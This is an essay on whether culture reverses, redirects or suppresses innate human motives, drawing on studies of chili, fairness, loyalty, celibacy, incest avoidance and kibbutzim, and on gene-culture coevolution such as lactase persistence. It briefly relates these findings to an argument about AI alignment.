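People learn tastes and duties from one another as well as techniques, and some of what they learn runs against innate drives. Diners eat food that burns their mouths, soldiers risk death alongside unrelated men, and monks give up sex. If culture can replace the motives that genes installed, then humans are learners whose original motives gave way as their abilities grew. But the same behaviour is evidence of how persistent those motives are if culture can only influence people by working through them.

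Behaviour alone cannot show whether culture overrode an innate motive or worked through it. A monk who keeps his vow may have lost interest in sex, or he may feel desire every day and resist it because he wants something else more. The answer also depends on what people feel and whether another innate drive could explain the new behaviour. Researchers have described drives that culture seems to have reversed, redirected or suppressed, and a few that persisted despite it.

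### Reversed: the burn of chili

Chili burns because capsaicin, its active chemical, activates a receptor in the pain pathway that also responds to heat, so the eater feels a burn without being scalded. Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, noticed that almost everyone over the age of five or six in a Mexican village liked this sensation. None of the village's animals did, although they ate chili every day in the leftovers, according to Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010). Exposure alone therefore cannot explain why the children came to like chili.

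Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, compared Mexican villagers with American students and found that chili eaters in both groups had mostly come to enjoy the burn itself, rather than just tolerating it for the flavour. In an interview for WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), Rozin attributed the difference between people who like chili and people who don't largely to social pressure and teaching. The change is not uniquely human. Rozin and a chimpanzee specialist worked with two domesticated chimpanzees that acquired a taste for spiced crackers. The chimpanzees lived among people in a way that the village's scavengers did not, but two animals are too few to show that living with people made the difference.

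It is less clear why people come to like pain. Rozin suggests that they enjoy chili much as they enjoy a roller coaster, because their bodies react as if they were in danger but they know they are not. In a teaching film from Macmillan, he reports that people most like the level of heat just below the one they find intolerable, and that thrill-seekers stop enjoying themselves if they don't feel safe. *The potential relationship between spicy taste and risk seeking* reports that several studies have linked a taste for chili to sensation seeking in general.

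The main challenge is that chili eaters may feel less of the burn. The Scientist's *Why Do Some People Like Spicy Food?* mentions that repeated exposure may dull sensitivity to the irritant. If so, part of the supposed reversal is numbness, and an experienced eater who enjoys a hot pepper may be feeling roughly what a beginner feels from a mild one. But numbness would explain only why people tolerate chili, not why they seek out the strongest burn they can bear.

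Culture changed a response that Rozin, in *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, describes as innately negative, but the change is narrow. Chili eaters still pull their hands away from a hot stove, and they enjoy the burn only as long as they believe it is harmless, which it is. Rozin also lists ways chili might benefit people, such as killing microbes or supplying vitamins, while allowing that the taste for it may be an accident. If chili is good for people, the learned liking corrected an aversion that had kept them from a useful food. People kept the drive to avoid injury but learned that one of its triggers was unreliable.

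### Redirected: fairness and loyalty

Some sense of fairness appears early in life and in other species. The review *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* cites evidence that human infants expect people to divide things evenly, and that primates, dogs and birds notice when another animal gets more than they do. How far people extend fairness to strangers varies, as does how much they will give up to enforce it.

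Joseph Henrich and colleagues measured this in 15 populations, including foragers, herders and Americans, and published the results in 2010 as *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. Participants played three games for real money with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse, and then both get nothing. In the third game, an onlooker can give up some of their own money to fine a player who divides the sum unfairly.

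In the dictator game, a purely selfish player would give nothing. Average gifts ranged from about a quarter of the sum to nearly half across populations. People gave more where households bought a larger share of their food instead of growing or hunting it, and people in larger communities were more willing to punish. Members of world religions also tended to give more, though not on every measure. Henrich and colleagues concluded that people learn to treat strangers decently from the markets and religions they live with, in addition to any innate tendency to do so.

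These are correlations among 15 populations, so it's possible that fair-minded peoples were quicker to join markets. A rival explanation is that people are generous when their reputation is at stake. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, ran a donation game with 501 people in 17 communities in north-western China, from small villages to large cities. People gave more in the small, stable communities, where neighbours know one another and a reputation lasts. This does not directly contradict Henrich, who linked community size to punishment, not generosity. But it suggests that much apparent fairness comes from an old concern for reputation.

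Loyalty is a clearer case of redirection. Several million years ago, human ancestors lived in small groups held together by kinship and the exchange of favours. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, argue that cumulative culture then made larger and more cooperative societies possible, and that people adapted to life in tribes. Modern states are thousands of times larger than any tribe, and they arose too recently for people to have evolved new instincts to suit them. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) think states rely on "work-arounds", institutions that get tribal instincts to serve much larger groups. Armies divide into regiments, companies and squads, so a soldier in a force of millions fights beside a handful of men he knows. Flags, uniforms and anthems give strangers the outward signs of a common tribe.

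Richerson and Boyd, in *Complex Societies*, tested this idea on the armies of the Second World War. The German army tended to keep men from the same region together and to rebuild depleted units behind the lines. The American army sent replacements forward one at a time, often to units where they knew nobody. Richerson and Boyd took the Germans' greater effectiveness, man for man, as a sign that an army fights better when it makes good use of small-group loyalty. The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since the two armies also differed in training, tactics and experience, and the German army executed thousands of its own men for desertion and similar offences. Still, the armies' practices fit the general idea, because generals would have little reason to care whether a soldier knew the man next to him if culture could directly install devotion to a state of eighty million people.

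Redirected loyalty also keeps some of its old character. Loeb (2025), in *Did Down-Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene-Culture Coevolution?*, observes that instinctive tribalism was useful to competing hunter-gatherer bands but is mostly a nuisance in a multi-ethnic state. An institution that draws on tribal feeling therefore risks dividing the people it was meant to unite.

### How a rule becomes something a person wants

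Institutions cannot watch everybody, and enforcing rules would take much more work if people kept them only under threat. Psychologists call it norm internalisation when a person comes to want to follow a rule they first followed to avoid punishment. A small child leaves a sibling's share of the cake alone because taking it would make a parent angry. After years of scolding and praise, the child feels ashamed at the thought of taking it. An adult may no longer be tempted, and may be indignant when someone else takes more than a fair share.

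A little arithmetic shows what this changes. Suppose that breaking a rule would gain someone *B*, that the chance of being caught is *p*, and that the penalty costs *S*. A person who acts from fear alone obeys when

*pS* > *B*

while one who would also feel guilt worth *G* obeys when

*pS* + *G* > *B*.

Suppose a fisherman could hide fish worth 10 from a shared catch, with a one in ten chance of paying a fine of 50. The expected penalty is only 5, so fear will not stop him. If his guilt would be as bad as losing 12, he leaves the fish alone, even on a night when nobody could catch him. We can therefore test whether a norm is internalised by seeing whether people keep it when *p*, the chance of being caught, falls to zero.

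Laboratory games come close to this test. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (Vromen 2017) describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players could pay into a common pool or keep their money and benefit from other people's contributions. In such games, contributions usually decline from round to round. Fehr and Gächter let players spend their own money to punish those who had not contributed, although the punisher gained nothing material by it. About 84 per cent of players did so at least once, and contributions rose. The players evidently already held a norm when they arrived, and many cared about it enough to spend their own money enforcing it.

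Sceptics reply that the players may not have felt that the game was anonymous. In a small group, almost any mean act would eventually become known, so people with a strong habit of guarding their reputation might keep doing so in a laboratory cubicle. Vromen also reports a long dispute over whether a taste for punishing cheats explains human cooperation or itself needs explaining. The researchers Vromen defends take the second view, and suppose that living among people who shunned rule-breakers favoured genes for internalising rules.

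Internalisation relies on innate drives at the start, but the resulting norm can work against them. Scolding and praise work only because the child already has the old motives of fearing anger and wanting approval. Once the rule is internalised, however, the adult may keep it even when that means going hungry, resisting lust or dying. The content of the rule comes from other people and, within wide limits, can be almost anything. This makes internalised norms the best candidates for motives that culture added, though whether they can override a strong drive for long is a separate question.

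### Apparently suppressed: the celibate monk

Lifelong celibacy, which is found in Christianity, Buddhism, Hinduism, Jainism and Sufi Islam, ends the celibate's own line of descent. But the celibate's genes may still do well if the family gains enough, because selection favours inclusive fitness, which counts relatives. This may weaken what looks like the clearest case of culture overriding an evolved drive.

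*Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a gain among Tibetan farmers and herders in Gansu, in western China. Until recently, many parents there sent a son to the local monastery, usually a second or later son and typically aged seven to ten. In 2017 the researchers surveyed 530 households in 21 villages, whose members included 268 living monks. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. The wives of monks' brothers had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one. Women gained nothing measurable from having a monk brother, which fits the idea that monks helped their brothers by leaving them more of the family's animals and land.

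Parents and sons have different interests in this arrangement. A boy shares on average half his genes with a full brother, so his celibacy benefits his genes only if the brother has more than two extra children for each child the boy forgoes. His parents are equally related to both boys, so their genes benefit if the brother has more than one extra child for each child forgone. In a model by Micheletti and colleagues, selection therefore favours celibacy only where parents make the decision. In Gansu, parents made the decision or at least had a large say in it.

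von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that the figures do not add up to a benefit. If a family has two sons and one becomes a monk, the other needs to have twice the usual number of children to make up for it, and 1.75 times is not enough. They also criticised the count of grandchildren. It included men with only one son, who would hardly ever send him to a monastery and who might differ from larger families in other ways. They asked for a comparison restricted to men with at least two sons.

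Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) supplied it in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*. Among 236 such men, those with a monk son had about 1.14 times as many grandchildren, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.86 to 1.51, so the data are compatible with a loss as well as a gain. The researchers had a better answer to the other objection. Younger brothers who stay laymen average 0.45 children, compared with 1.08 for firstborn men, so a firstborn would need only about 1.4 times as many children to make up for those a younger brother would have had. Among firstborn men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the rest.

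That estimate is uncertain too, with an interval from 1.12 to 2.27. The average for younger brothers may also be misleading, because the sample included men in their teens or twenties, and younger brothers have had less time to start a family. Having a son become a monk probably reduced his parents' number of grandchildren only slightly, and may not have reduced it at all. Micheletti and colleagues say their model predicts an advantage for monks' fathers while the practice is spreading and no difference once it has settled. Since either result would fit, only a clear disadvantage for monks' fathers could have counted against the model.

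Evidence from elsewhere gives the family explanation some support. In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) examined ethnographic records of 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. It was less common where men could take several wives, and somewhat more common where families handed down land. Among the societies with celibates, monks were more likely where the groom's side paid for a marriage and nuns where the bride's side did, as expected if parents were saving the cost of a wedding. Several of these estimates are weak. The estimated probability of a link in the predicted direction was 93 per cent for monks but only 76 per cent for nuns. Šaffa and colleagues also inferred rivalry between siblings from marriage customs without measuring it, and counted a society as having no celibacy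 when ethnographers had not mentioned any.

None of this research measured desire. A boy who enters a monastery at eight has not yet felt the drive he is renouncing, and a survey of births cannot show whether he feels it at twenty. The evidence does cover the parents' motives. Tibetan parents have given reasons such as religious merit, advice from a monk or lama to send an ill son to the monastery if he recovered, poverty, and a wish to keep the herd undivided. Some of these are ordinary family concerns. Having a monk in the family may also have benefited older relatives, since *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* reports lower death rates over seven years among older Tibetans with a monk in the household. If the family explanation is right, celibacy in Gansu restrained one person's sex drive partly to serve other people's attachment to their children and grandchildren. The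 monks were also a minority, and they received a livelihood and a respected position in return.

### Resisted: partners who grew up together

The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with one another, which would prevent inbreeding. People cannot perceive shared genes, but in most societies the children a person grows up with are their siblings, so an aversion based on shared childhood would usually apply to the right people. It should also develop between unrelated children who grow up together, and two societies have provided something like a test of this.

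In northern Taiwan, some families adopted a baby girl, raised her as a daughter and later married her to their son. This "minor" marriage was cheaper than the "major" form, in which bride and groom first met on their wedding day. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared the outcomes of more than 14,000 marriages. Shor and Simchai (2009) summarise his results in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*. Major marriages produced 25 per cent more children than minor ones, which were two and a half times as likely to end in divorce. Minor marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often the younger the girl was when adopted, especially if she was under three. A textbook from Pearson adds that couples raised together were also more likely to have affairs.

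Wolf's critics suggest other reasons why these marriages might fail. Adoption may have been traumatic for the girls, their new families may have treated them worse than the sons they were to marry, and a minor marriage brought less ceremony and standing. The effect of age at adoption makes the last explanation less likely, because a girl adopted at five had the same modest wedding as one adopted at one. It is weaker evidence against mistreatment, since a girl who arrived earlier would have suffered it for longer. Justine McCabe found a similar pattern without adoption in a Lebanese village. Cousins whose fathers were brothers had often grown up together, and those who married each other had 23 per cent fewer children than other couples and divorced four times as often.

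Shor and Simchai's best objection is to the word "aversion", since the minor marriages still produced more than four children on average. Parents who wanted such a match could arrange it, and the couple mostly did what everyone expected of them. But a shared childhood made these marriages less fertile and less stable than others.

The Israeli kibbutzim, collective farming communities founded in the early twentieth century, provided the other test. Children there grew up in groups of about 15, usually of the same age, and ate, bathed and slept in a communal house. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages from 211 kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group, though he estimated that about 4 per cent, or roughly 110, should have been. None of the 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. He argued that parents and neighbours favoured marriages within the group,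 so only an innate aversion could explain their rarity.

Later researchers disputed almost every part of this. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a reanalysis by John Hartung, who found that the number of marriages was close to what chance would predict, given the other partners available. Most young people from kibbutzim left for military service, where they met many of these partners. Several observers also reported that the communities discouraged romance within the group.

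Nobody had asked people raised together on kibbutzim what they felt about each other, so Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had spent at least their first six years in a children's house. A third recalled strong attraction to someone in their group, and another fifth recalled moderate attraction. About 43 per cent had been indifferent, and only two people described anything like aversion. Yet only three of the 60 had had full consensual sex with a member of their group. Half said they had not wanted to damage the group, and about a third had picked up the message that such relationships were wrong. One woman who had been attracted to a classmate had felt that any children they had would be disabled, an idea that Shor and Simchai say she could have got only from the people around her.

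These answers describe an internalised norm well, since there was seldom a formal ban and the interviewees policed themselves. They also count against a strong version of Westermarck's theory, in which a shared childhood leaves people disgusted at the thought of sex with one another. They are less damaging to a weaker version. Interviewees had on average six peers of the opposite sex, and were counted as attracted to their peers if they were attracted to any one of them. Some said that their classmates attracted them less than other people did, and the study had no comparison group to show how common this was. Critics also suspected that face-to-face interviews had encouraged people to exaggerate their attraction, though Shor and Simchai think that embarrassment would have made them understate it.

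Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim. The longer men had lived with a female peer, the less the idea of sex with her appealed to them. Women showed the opposite pattern, which Westermarck's theory does not predict. Together, the studies support a modest dampening of attraction, and most of the evidence comes from Taiwan. The kibbutzim are a poor test of whether this effect can resist culture, because the culture there seems to have discouraged attraction between peers too.

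### The end of the children's houses

The kibbutz founders also challenged a stronger drive, the attachment between parents and their own children. Guided by Zionist and Marxist ideals, they wanted to replace private households with common ownership and equal work. From birth, children lived in a communal house with a trained caregiver, spent two to four hours each afternoon with their parents, and returned to the house to sleep. Few modern communities have gone so far in reorganising family life, and kibbutz members did it voluntarily and believed in it.

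Several generations grew up under this arrangement over several decades. Most kibbutzim began to give it up in the late 1970s, and by the early 1990s none still practised communal child-rearing. Children again slept at home and grew up in their families' households.

Parental love may well have helped defeat doctrine here, but the timing allows other explanations. Shor and Simchai describe how the movement's original ideals, including its stress on group unity, gradually dissolved, and members who cared less about equality would have had less reason to keep any demanding communal practice. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether parents pressed for change while they still believed in the rest of the system. Parents also remained attached to their own children in the meantime. The founders never abolished the afternoon visits, and the children knew who their parents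 were. At its most ambitious, the experiment limited parents' time with their own children but did not transfer their attachment to the community's children as a whole.

### Which drives bent, and which held

Culture was most successful at changing what drives are directed at. Children have to learn which foods are safe and who belongs to their group, because genes cannot specify which plants and neighbours a child will meet. A cuisine or an army can therefore redirect the drives that depend on this learning. Parental attachment and the dampening of sexual desire between childhood companions are harder to redirect, since they respond to cues that arise early in life regardless of what anyone teaches. Social pressure partly overcame both, but marriages between childhood companions in Taiwan led to more divorces and smaller families, and the kibbutzim eventually stopped trying to loosen parental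 attachment.

Loeb proposes instead that all human instincts are weak. On this hypothesis, genetic changes weakened the hormonal and other signals that govern social behaviour in most mammals, so people had to invent customs to replace them. That would explain why mating, child-rearing and diet vary so much between societies. It explains less well why some drives have been so much harder for culture to change than others, though Loeb expects the remaining instincts to limit what a culture can do.

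The idea that culture works through old drives needs caution for two reasons. First, it is very easy to confirm, because almost any behaviour can be traced to some innate motive chosen after the fact. Eating chili can be explained as thrill-seeking, and monasticism as family feeling. Second, failed customs leave few records. A community that demanded too much of its members would usually have collapsed before an anthropologist arrived, so the surviving customs are bound to look well fitted to human nature. The kibbutz is useful evidence partly because its retreat from its earlier customs was documented.

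Even so, the cases look much more like old drives attached to new objects than like values that failed to generalise. Loyalty extended from the band to the nation, and concern for fairness extended, unevenly, to anonymous strangers. In the Taiwanese marriages, a response that normally prevents sexual attraction between siblings seems to have generalised too broadly. Its cue is a shared childhood, so it also arose between people who grew up together but were not siblings, much as the liking for sweetness extended to the sugar in supermarket food. Internalised norms are the partial exception, because people acquire wants whose content came from other people, and sometimes keep them at great personal sacrifice.

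This pattern fits the 2025 version of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than the 2022 version, in which alignment fails to keep up with abilities. The human drives examined here mostly did keep up, in that they continued to motivate people in societies unlike any that had shaped them. Nobody could have predicted from the drives alone where they would lead, as the 2025 book's argument implies. But culture also gave people some influence over where they led, since parents, priests and generals learned by trial and error what the people in their charge could be taught to want.

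## Did culture change the genes behind human motives?

Natural selection continued while parents, priests and generals shaped what people wanted, and it may have altered the genes behind human motives. The argument from evolution assumes that modern people have much the same drives as their Stone Age ancestors. Whether this is true depends on how fast genes change in response to a new custom, and on whether these genetic changes have affected minds as well as bodies.

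### How a custom changes a gene

*Not by Selection Alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) describes gene-culture coevolution as a feedback loop. People copy a practice from one another until it is common. The practice changes the conditions they live in, such as what they eat or which diseases they catch. People whose genes suit the new conditions leave slightly more surviving children, who inherit those genes. After many generations the genes are common, which may make the practice more worthwhile and help it spread further.

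Culture can change which genes are common without anyone intending it. Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, give the example of farmers who cleared land by slashing and burning. Water collected in the clearings, and the farmers came into more contact with the mosquitoes that carry malaria. One variant of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, gives people who inherit it from one parent some protection against malaria, but causes anaemia in those who inherit it from both. The variant became more common as this kind of farming spread.

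Each round of the loop has only a small effect. Suppose that a variant makes up a share *p* of all copies of a gene, and that each copy leaves a fraction *s* more descendants than the alternative does. In the simplest model, the variant's odds grow by the same factor in every generation:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = (1 + *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

A gene variant that has a 1 per cent advantage and starts at 1 per cent of copies reaches only 2.7 per cent after 100 generations, but 59 per cent after 500.

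### Milk

Infants digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people stop producing much lactase as they grow up, but many people in Europe, Africa, the Middle East and southern Asia keep producing it for life, a trait called lactase persistence. Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, traced both milk use and the gene variant behind this trait. They compiled nearly 7,000 residues of animal fat from pottery at 554 sites and worked out which ones came from milk. They compared the results with DNA from about 1,800 prehistoric people.

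The record of milk fat begins around 7000 BC, and the first farmers took dairying with them into most of Europe. The earliest person known to have had the main Eurasian variant for lactase persistence lived around 4700–4600 BC. The variant didn't become reasonably common until about 2000 BC.

These dates give an idea of the correction lag, the time between a change in what a learner can do and the outer process adjusting its motives. They concern digestion rather than a motive because no motive has left such a good record. The earliest known carrier lived around 4650 BC, about 2,350 years (84 generations of 28 years) after the earliest known milk fat, which dates from around 7000 BC. The variant became reasonably common around 2000 BC, about 5,000 years (180 generations) after that milk fat. The true lag could be longer, because the ages at which herders slaughtered sheep and goats suggest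 that people in south-west Asia were already milking them in the ninth millennium BC. The lag was shorter in the parts of Europe that took up dairying late.

The response was slow even though selection was unusually strong. Evershed and colleagues describe lactase persistence as the most strongly selected single-gene trait to evolve in these populations over the past 10,000 years, and they estimate its advantage at 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per generation. By the formula above, a variant with that advantage would take 142 to 219 generations, or roughly 4,000 to 6,100 years, to rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent of copies of the gene.

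Almost everyone accepts that dairying led to the spread of the gene variant that lets adults digest milk, but why the variant was useful is less clear. If its only benefit was nourishment from milk, it should have spread fastest where people used the most milk. A model that assumed this explained the ancient DNA no better than one in which selection was the same everywhere. In a large sample of present-day Britons, about 92 per cent of people without the variant mainly drink fresh cow's milk, and the variant has no meaningful effect on mortality or on how many children people have.

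Evershed and colleagues therefore suspect that undigested lactose was dangerous mainly to people who were starving or already ill, because it causes diarrhoea, which can kill them but only inconveniences a healthy adult. They tested this with indirect measures of famine and disease. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection followed rises and falls in population than if selection was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed the density of settlement. If they are right, farming both supplied the milk and exposed people to the crop failures and crowding that made undigested lactose dangerous.

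Eastern Africa had a similar delay. *Ancient proteins provide evidence of dairy consumption in eastern Africa* reports milk proteins in the hardened dental plaque of people who lived at least 6,000 years ago, when the genetic adaptation was still absent or rare there.

### A taste for alcohol

Researchers have much less evidence about motives than about milk drinking, which left residues in pots. Alcohol may be the closest parallel to milk. Genes for breaking down alcohol vary greatly between regions and show signs of recent selection. Kasser and colleagues mention that some East Asian variants may have spread in response to rice farming, which led people to drink more. Some of these variants make a toxic by-product build up, so drinking causes flushing and nausea, and carriers tend to drink less. If this account is right, selection reduced drinking by changing how the body processes alcohol,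 without requiring changes to the brain's reward system.

Other proposed changes do concern the brain. They include a new readiness to adopt norms, a reduced tendency to fly into a rage, and a general weakening of instinct.

### A readiness to adopt norms

People can come to want to follow a rule for its own sake only if their brains allow it. *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) simulates how this capacity could have evolved among individuals who began without it. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024) reruns essentially the same model with a wider range of norms.

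In Kido and Takezawa's version, people live in groups of 16 and face 40 rounds of a shared task. Each person decides whether to contribute, and whether to punish those who don't. Both choices are costly to the person who makes them, while everyone in the group shares the benefits of the task. A norm places some value on contributing and some value on punishing. In outline, people choose whatever gives them the highest

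utility = (1 − α) × material payoff + α × value of following the norm

where α is an inherited number between 0 and 1 that represents how much a person cares about the norm. Suppose that contributing would leave someone 2 points worse off and that the norm values it at 5. The person contributes if 5α is greater than 2(1 − α), which requires an α above 2/7, or about 0.29. The simulated populations start with values of α no higher than 0.05, so almost everyone is selfish.

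Within a group, selection always works against a high α, because people who care about the norm make sacrifices that their selfish neighbours avoid. But groups whose members contribute more are more likely to survive and multiply. Migration keeps groups genetically alike, so biologists often doubt that competition between groups can outweigh competition within them. In this simulation half of each group leaves in every generation, but punishment largely overcomes the problem. Once more than half of a group's members punish, nearly everyone contributes, including selfish people who want to avoid the penalty. Groups with nearly the same genes can therefore behave very differently, and which groups survive depends on how they behave.

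The results depended heavily on what the norm promoted. When it mainly promoted punishment, α rose to between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80 per cent of people contributed. Gavrilets and Richerson had already found that norms promoting only contribution were ineffective, and Kido and Takezawa found that promoting contribution could even backfire. When the norm valued contributing at 1 and punishing at 0.5, only about 3 per cent of people contributed, probably because free riders exploited anyone who cared about the norm. Gavrilets and Richerson also found that people usually came to care moderately about norms, though some populations included a few individuals who would make extreme sacrifices for the group and others whom norms did not affect.

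In one typical run of the model, the capacity to internalise norms took about 1,200 generations to evolve (roughly 34,000 years, at 28 years a generation). Cooperation then became common within about another hundred. These figures depend on the selection strength the modellers chose, so they can't be used to date events in prehistory. But they show how a slow genetic change could make possible a much faster change in behaviour.

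A serious weakness of the model is that the norm is always good for the group and never changes, even over 30,000 generations. Real norms change within a lifetime and can be useless or harmful, and a person who readily adopts norms will adopt those too. Kido and Takezawa partly addressed this by adding an inherited tendency to follow the majority, whatever the majority does. This tendency did not evolve from scratch in the shared tasks. But if people already had it for other reasons, cooperation arose under many more conditions, and about 60 per cent of people contributed even when the norm did not encourage them to at all.

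Psychological evidence is compatible with the model. Kido and Takezawa cite findings that young children readily pick up local norms and that the brain's reward circuits become active when people follow them. But praise and scolding might produce the same results in a brain with no special adaptation for norms. The model makes the idea coherent, but there is no direct evidence that the change happened. Researchers have not identified genes corresponding to α, or shown that such genes became more common as culture developed.

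### Tamer people

The self-domestication hypothesis holds that selection made humans less aggressive, much as it made dogs less aggressive than wolves. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, who defends it in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), distinguishes violence committed in a rage from planned violence. He argues that once people had language, weaker members of a group could conspire to kill a violent bully. Over thousands of generations, men with uncontrollable tempers left fewer descendants, and such tempers became rarer. Planned violence did not decline in the same way, because the executioners relied on it.

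The evidence comes mainly from anatomy and other animals. Domesticated mammals often have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild relatives, and modern humans have flatter faces and smaller brow ridges than Neanderthals. Selection on temperament can work quickly if it is strong enough. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest as parents. Within a few decades many of the foxes sought human company, and some had floppy ears and patchy coats.

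In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes came from stock that Canadian fur farmers had already bred for decades, and that patchy coats had appeared in that stock before the experiment began. This casts doubt on the idea that tameness brings a standard set of bodily changes, and therefore on using human skulls as evidence of temperament. Softer food could also explain smaller faces. The hypothesis has more physical evidence than the norm model does, but all of it is indirect.

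### Weaker instincts

Loeb hypothesises that genetic changes weakened human instincts and that culture filled the resulting gap. One advantage of this hypothesis is that weakening an existing response does not require a new gene. A mutation could, for example, reduce the number of sensors for a signal or make the body react to it less strongly.

Loeb concentrates on smell, which governs much of the social life of other animals. Argentine ants in the American Southwest seem to have stopped developing a distinctive scent for each new colony. Millions of their nests now live side by side across hundreds of miles without fighting. Humans have less than 5 per cent as many smell receptors as dogs, and Loeb suggests that our poor sense of smell made it easier to live among strangers.

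The timing is a problem for this example because, according to research that Loeb cites, the genes for detecting pheromones (scents that affect other animals' behaviour) began to decay about 23 million years ago, long before anything like human culture. Culture cannot have caused that early loss, though the loss may have helped to make culture possible. The loss also coincided with a growing reliance on sight. Nor does a weak sense of smell need to mean weak instincts in general. Loeb describes how the hormones of parenthood still alter the behaviour of mothers and fathers.

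Loeb proposes testing the idea by comparing smell-receptor genes in living people and extinct relatives, once researchers know which behaviours different scents trigger. For now, the idea is the most speculative of the proposals. There is good evidence that humans are unusually flexible, but greater intelligence and more learning could explain that without any weakening of instinct.

### What ancient DNA shows

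With enough ancient genomes, researchers can track how common gene variants are over time. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, did this with nearly 16,000 genomes covering the last 10,000 years. Variants can spread through chance or migration as well as selection, so the researchers developed a method to separate steady selection from other causes. Dutchen (2026), in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, reports that they found selection on hundreds of genes, up from the dozens previously known.

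Selection therefore continued after culture took off, but it is harder to say whether it changed motives. *Scientists use ancient DNA to reveal how natural selection shaped West Eurasians* (Petrova, 2026) mentions behavioural traits among those the study examined. A 2024 preprint of the research reported that combinations of genetic variants now associated with more years of schooling became more common, while combinations associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia became less common.

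These links come from comparing the genomes of large numbers of living volunteers with facts about their lives. People with certain variants have, on average, slightly more schooling. There were no schools in the early Neolithic, so the variants must have spread for some other reason. They may have made people more patient or curious, but many genes affect several parts of the body, so the variants could equally have spread because they helped people resist an infection. The associations with behaviour are also small, and they can partly reflect differences in ancestry or upbringing. More than half of the selected genes have known links to disease or other traits, but Dutchen stresses that it is not yet clear what made each one advantageous.

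The survey also covers only West Eurasia since about the beginning of farming, so it cannot show whether motives that all humans share changed during the much longer period before that.

### How culture protects genes from selection

Culture can also keep genes as they are, most simply by solving a problem before natural selection does. Fermenting milk into yoghurt removes some of the lactose, so people who cannot digest lactose are at less of a disadvantage. Callaway (2022) notes in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* that lactose tolerance has never been common on the Mongolian steppe. Fermentation may help explain why dairying is nevertheless widespread there.

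The same reasoning applies to motives. If a strict upbringing keeps hot-tempered people out of fights, they may have as many children as anyone else, in which case hot tempers will not become rarer. If the group lets the fights happen and then kills the offenders, selection against hot tempers becomes stronger. Selection against a motive should therefore be weaker when culture prevents the resulting behaviour and stronger when culture punishes it.

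Fogarty and Otto studied a less obvious effect, which they call cultural interference. Suppose a new gene variant and a new custom each give people 10 per cent more offspring, and both together give 21 per cent more. The variant first appears in a single person, who may happen to follow the old custom. If that person's descendants inherit the variant but keep the old custom, they will have no advantage over the growing number of people who follow the new one. In simulations, this interference made useful variants die out more often and spread more slowly.

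This kind of interference happens only if children nearly always learn the custom from the parent whom they resemble at that gene. If they often learn from the other parent, some people soon have both the variant and the new custom. Most customs probably do not pass down families so faithfully, so it may be rare.

The outcome is different if the variant affects which custom a child prefers to copy. The variant spreads faster than it otherwise would if it inclines people towards the more useful custom, and more slowly if it inclines them towards the less useful one. This effect doesn't require nearly such exact copying. It also bears more closely on motives, because culture can favour genes that make people want to learn the right things.

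Fogarty and Otto also found that a successful custom can make common a genetic variant that does nothing for survival or reproduction, if the people who adopt the custom tend to carry the variant. The genome then shows signs of selection anyway, which is another reason for caution about claims that selection favoured a particular kind of behaviour.

### Did competition between groups matter?

The norm model depends on competition between groups, and many evolutionary psychologists doubt that such competition shaped human nature. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues defend its importance in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016). They argue that groups differ in their customs, and that the customs of successful groups spread through conquest, migration and imitation. In their view, people who lived for a long time under customs that rewarded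 cooperation and punished selfishness also evolved more sociable emotions.

Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *The sketch is blank*, reply that the theory has only explained after the fact that humans use language, punish one another and have religion, which they consider a poor result for 30 years of work. They also see no need for genetic changes of the kind Richerson and colleagues propose, because people already had flexible ways of judging when aggression would benefit them. Police forces can make use of those abilities even though no Stone Age society had police, just as cheesecake appeals to appetites that evolved before it existed.

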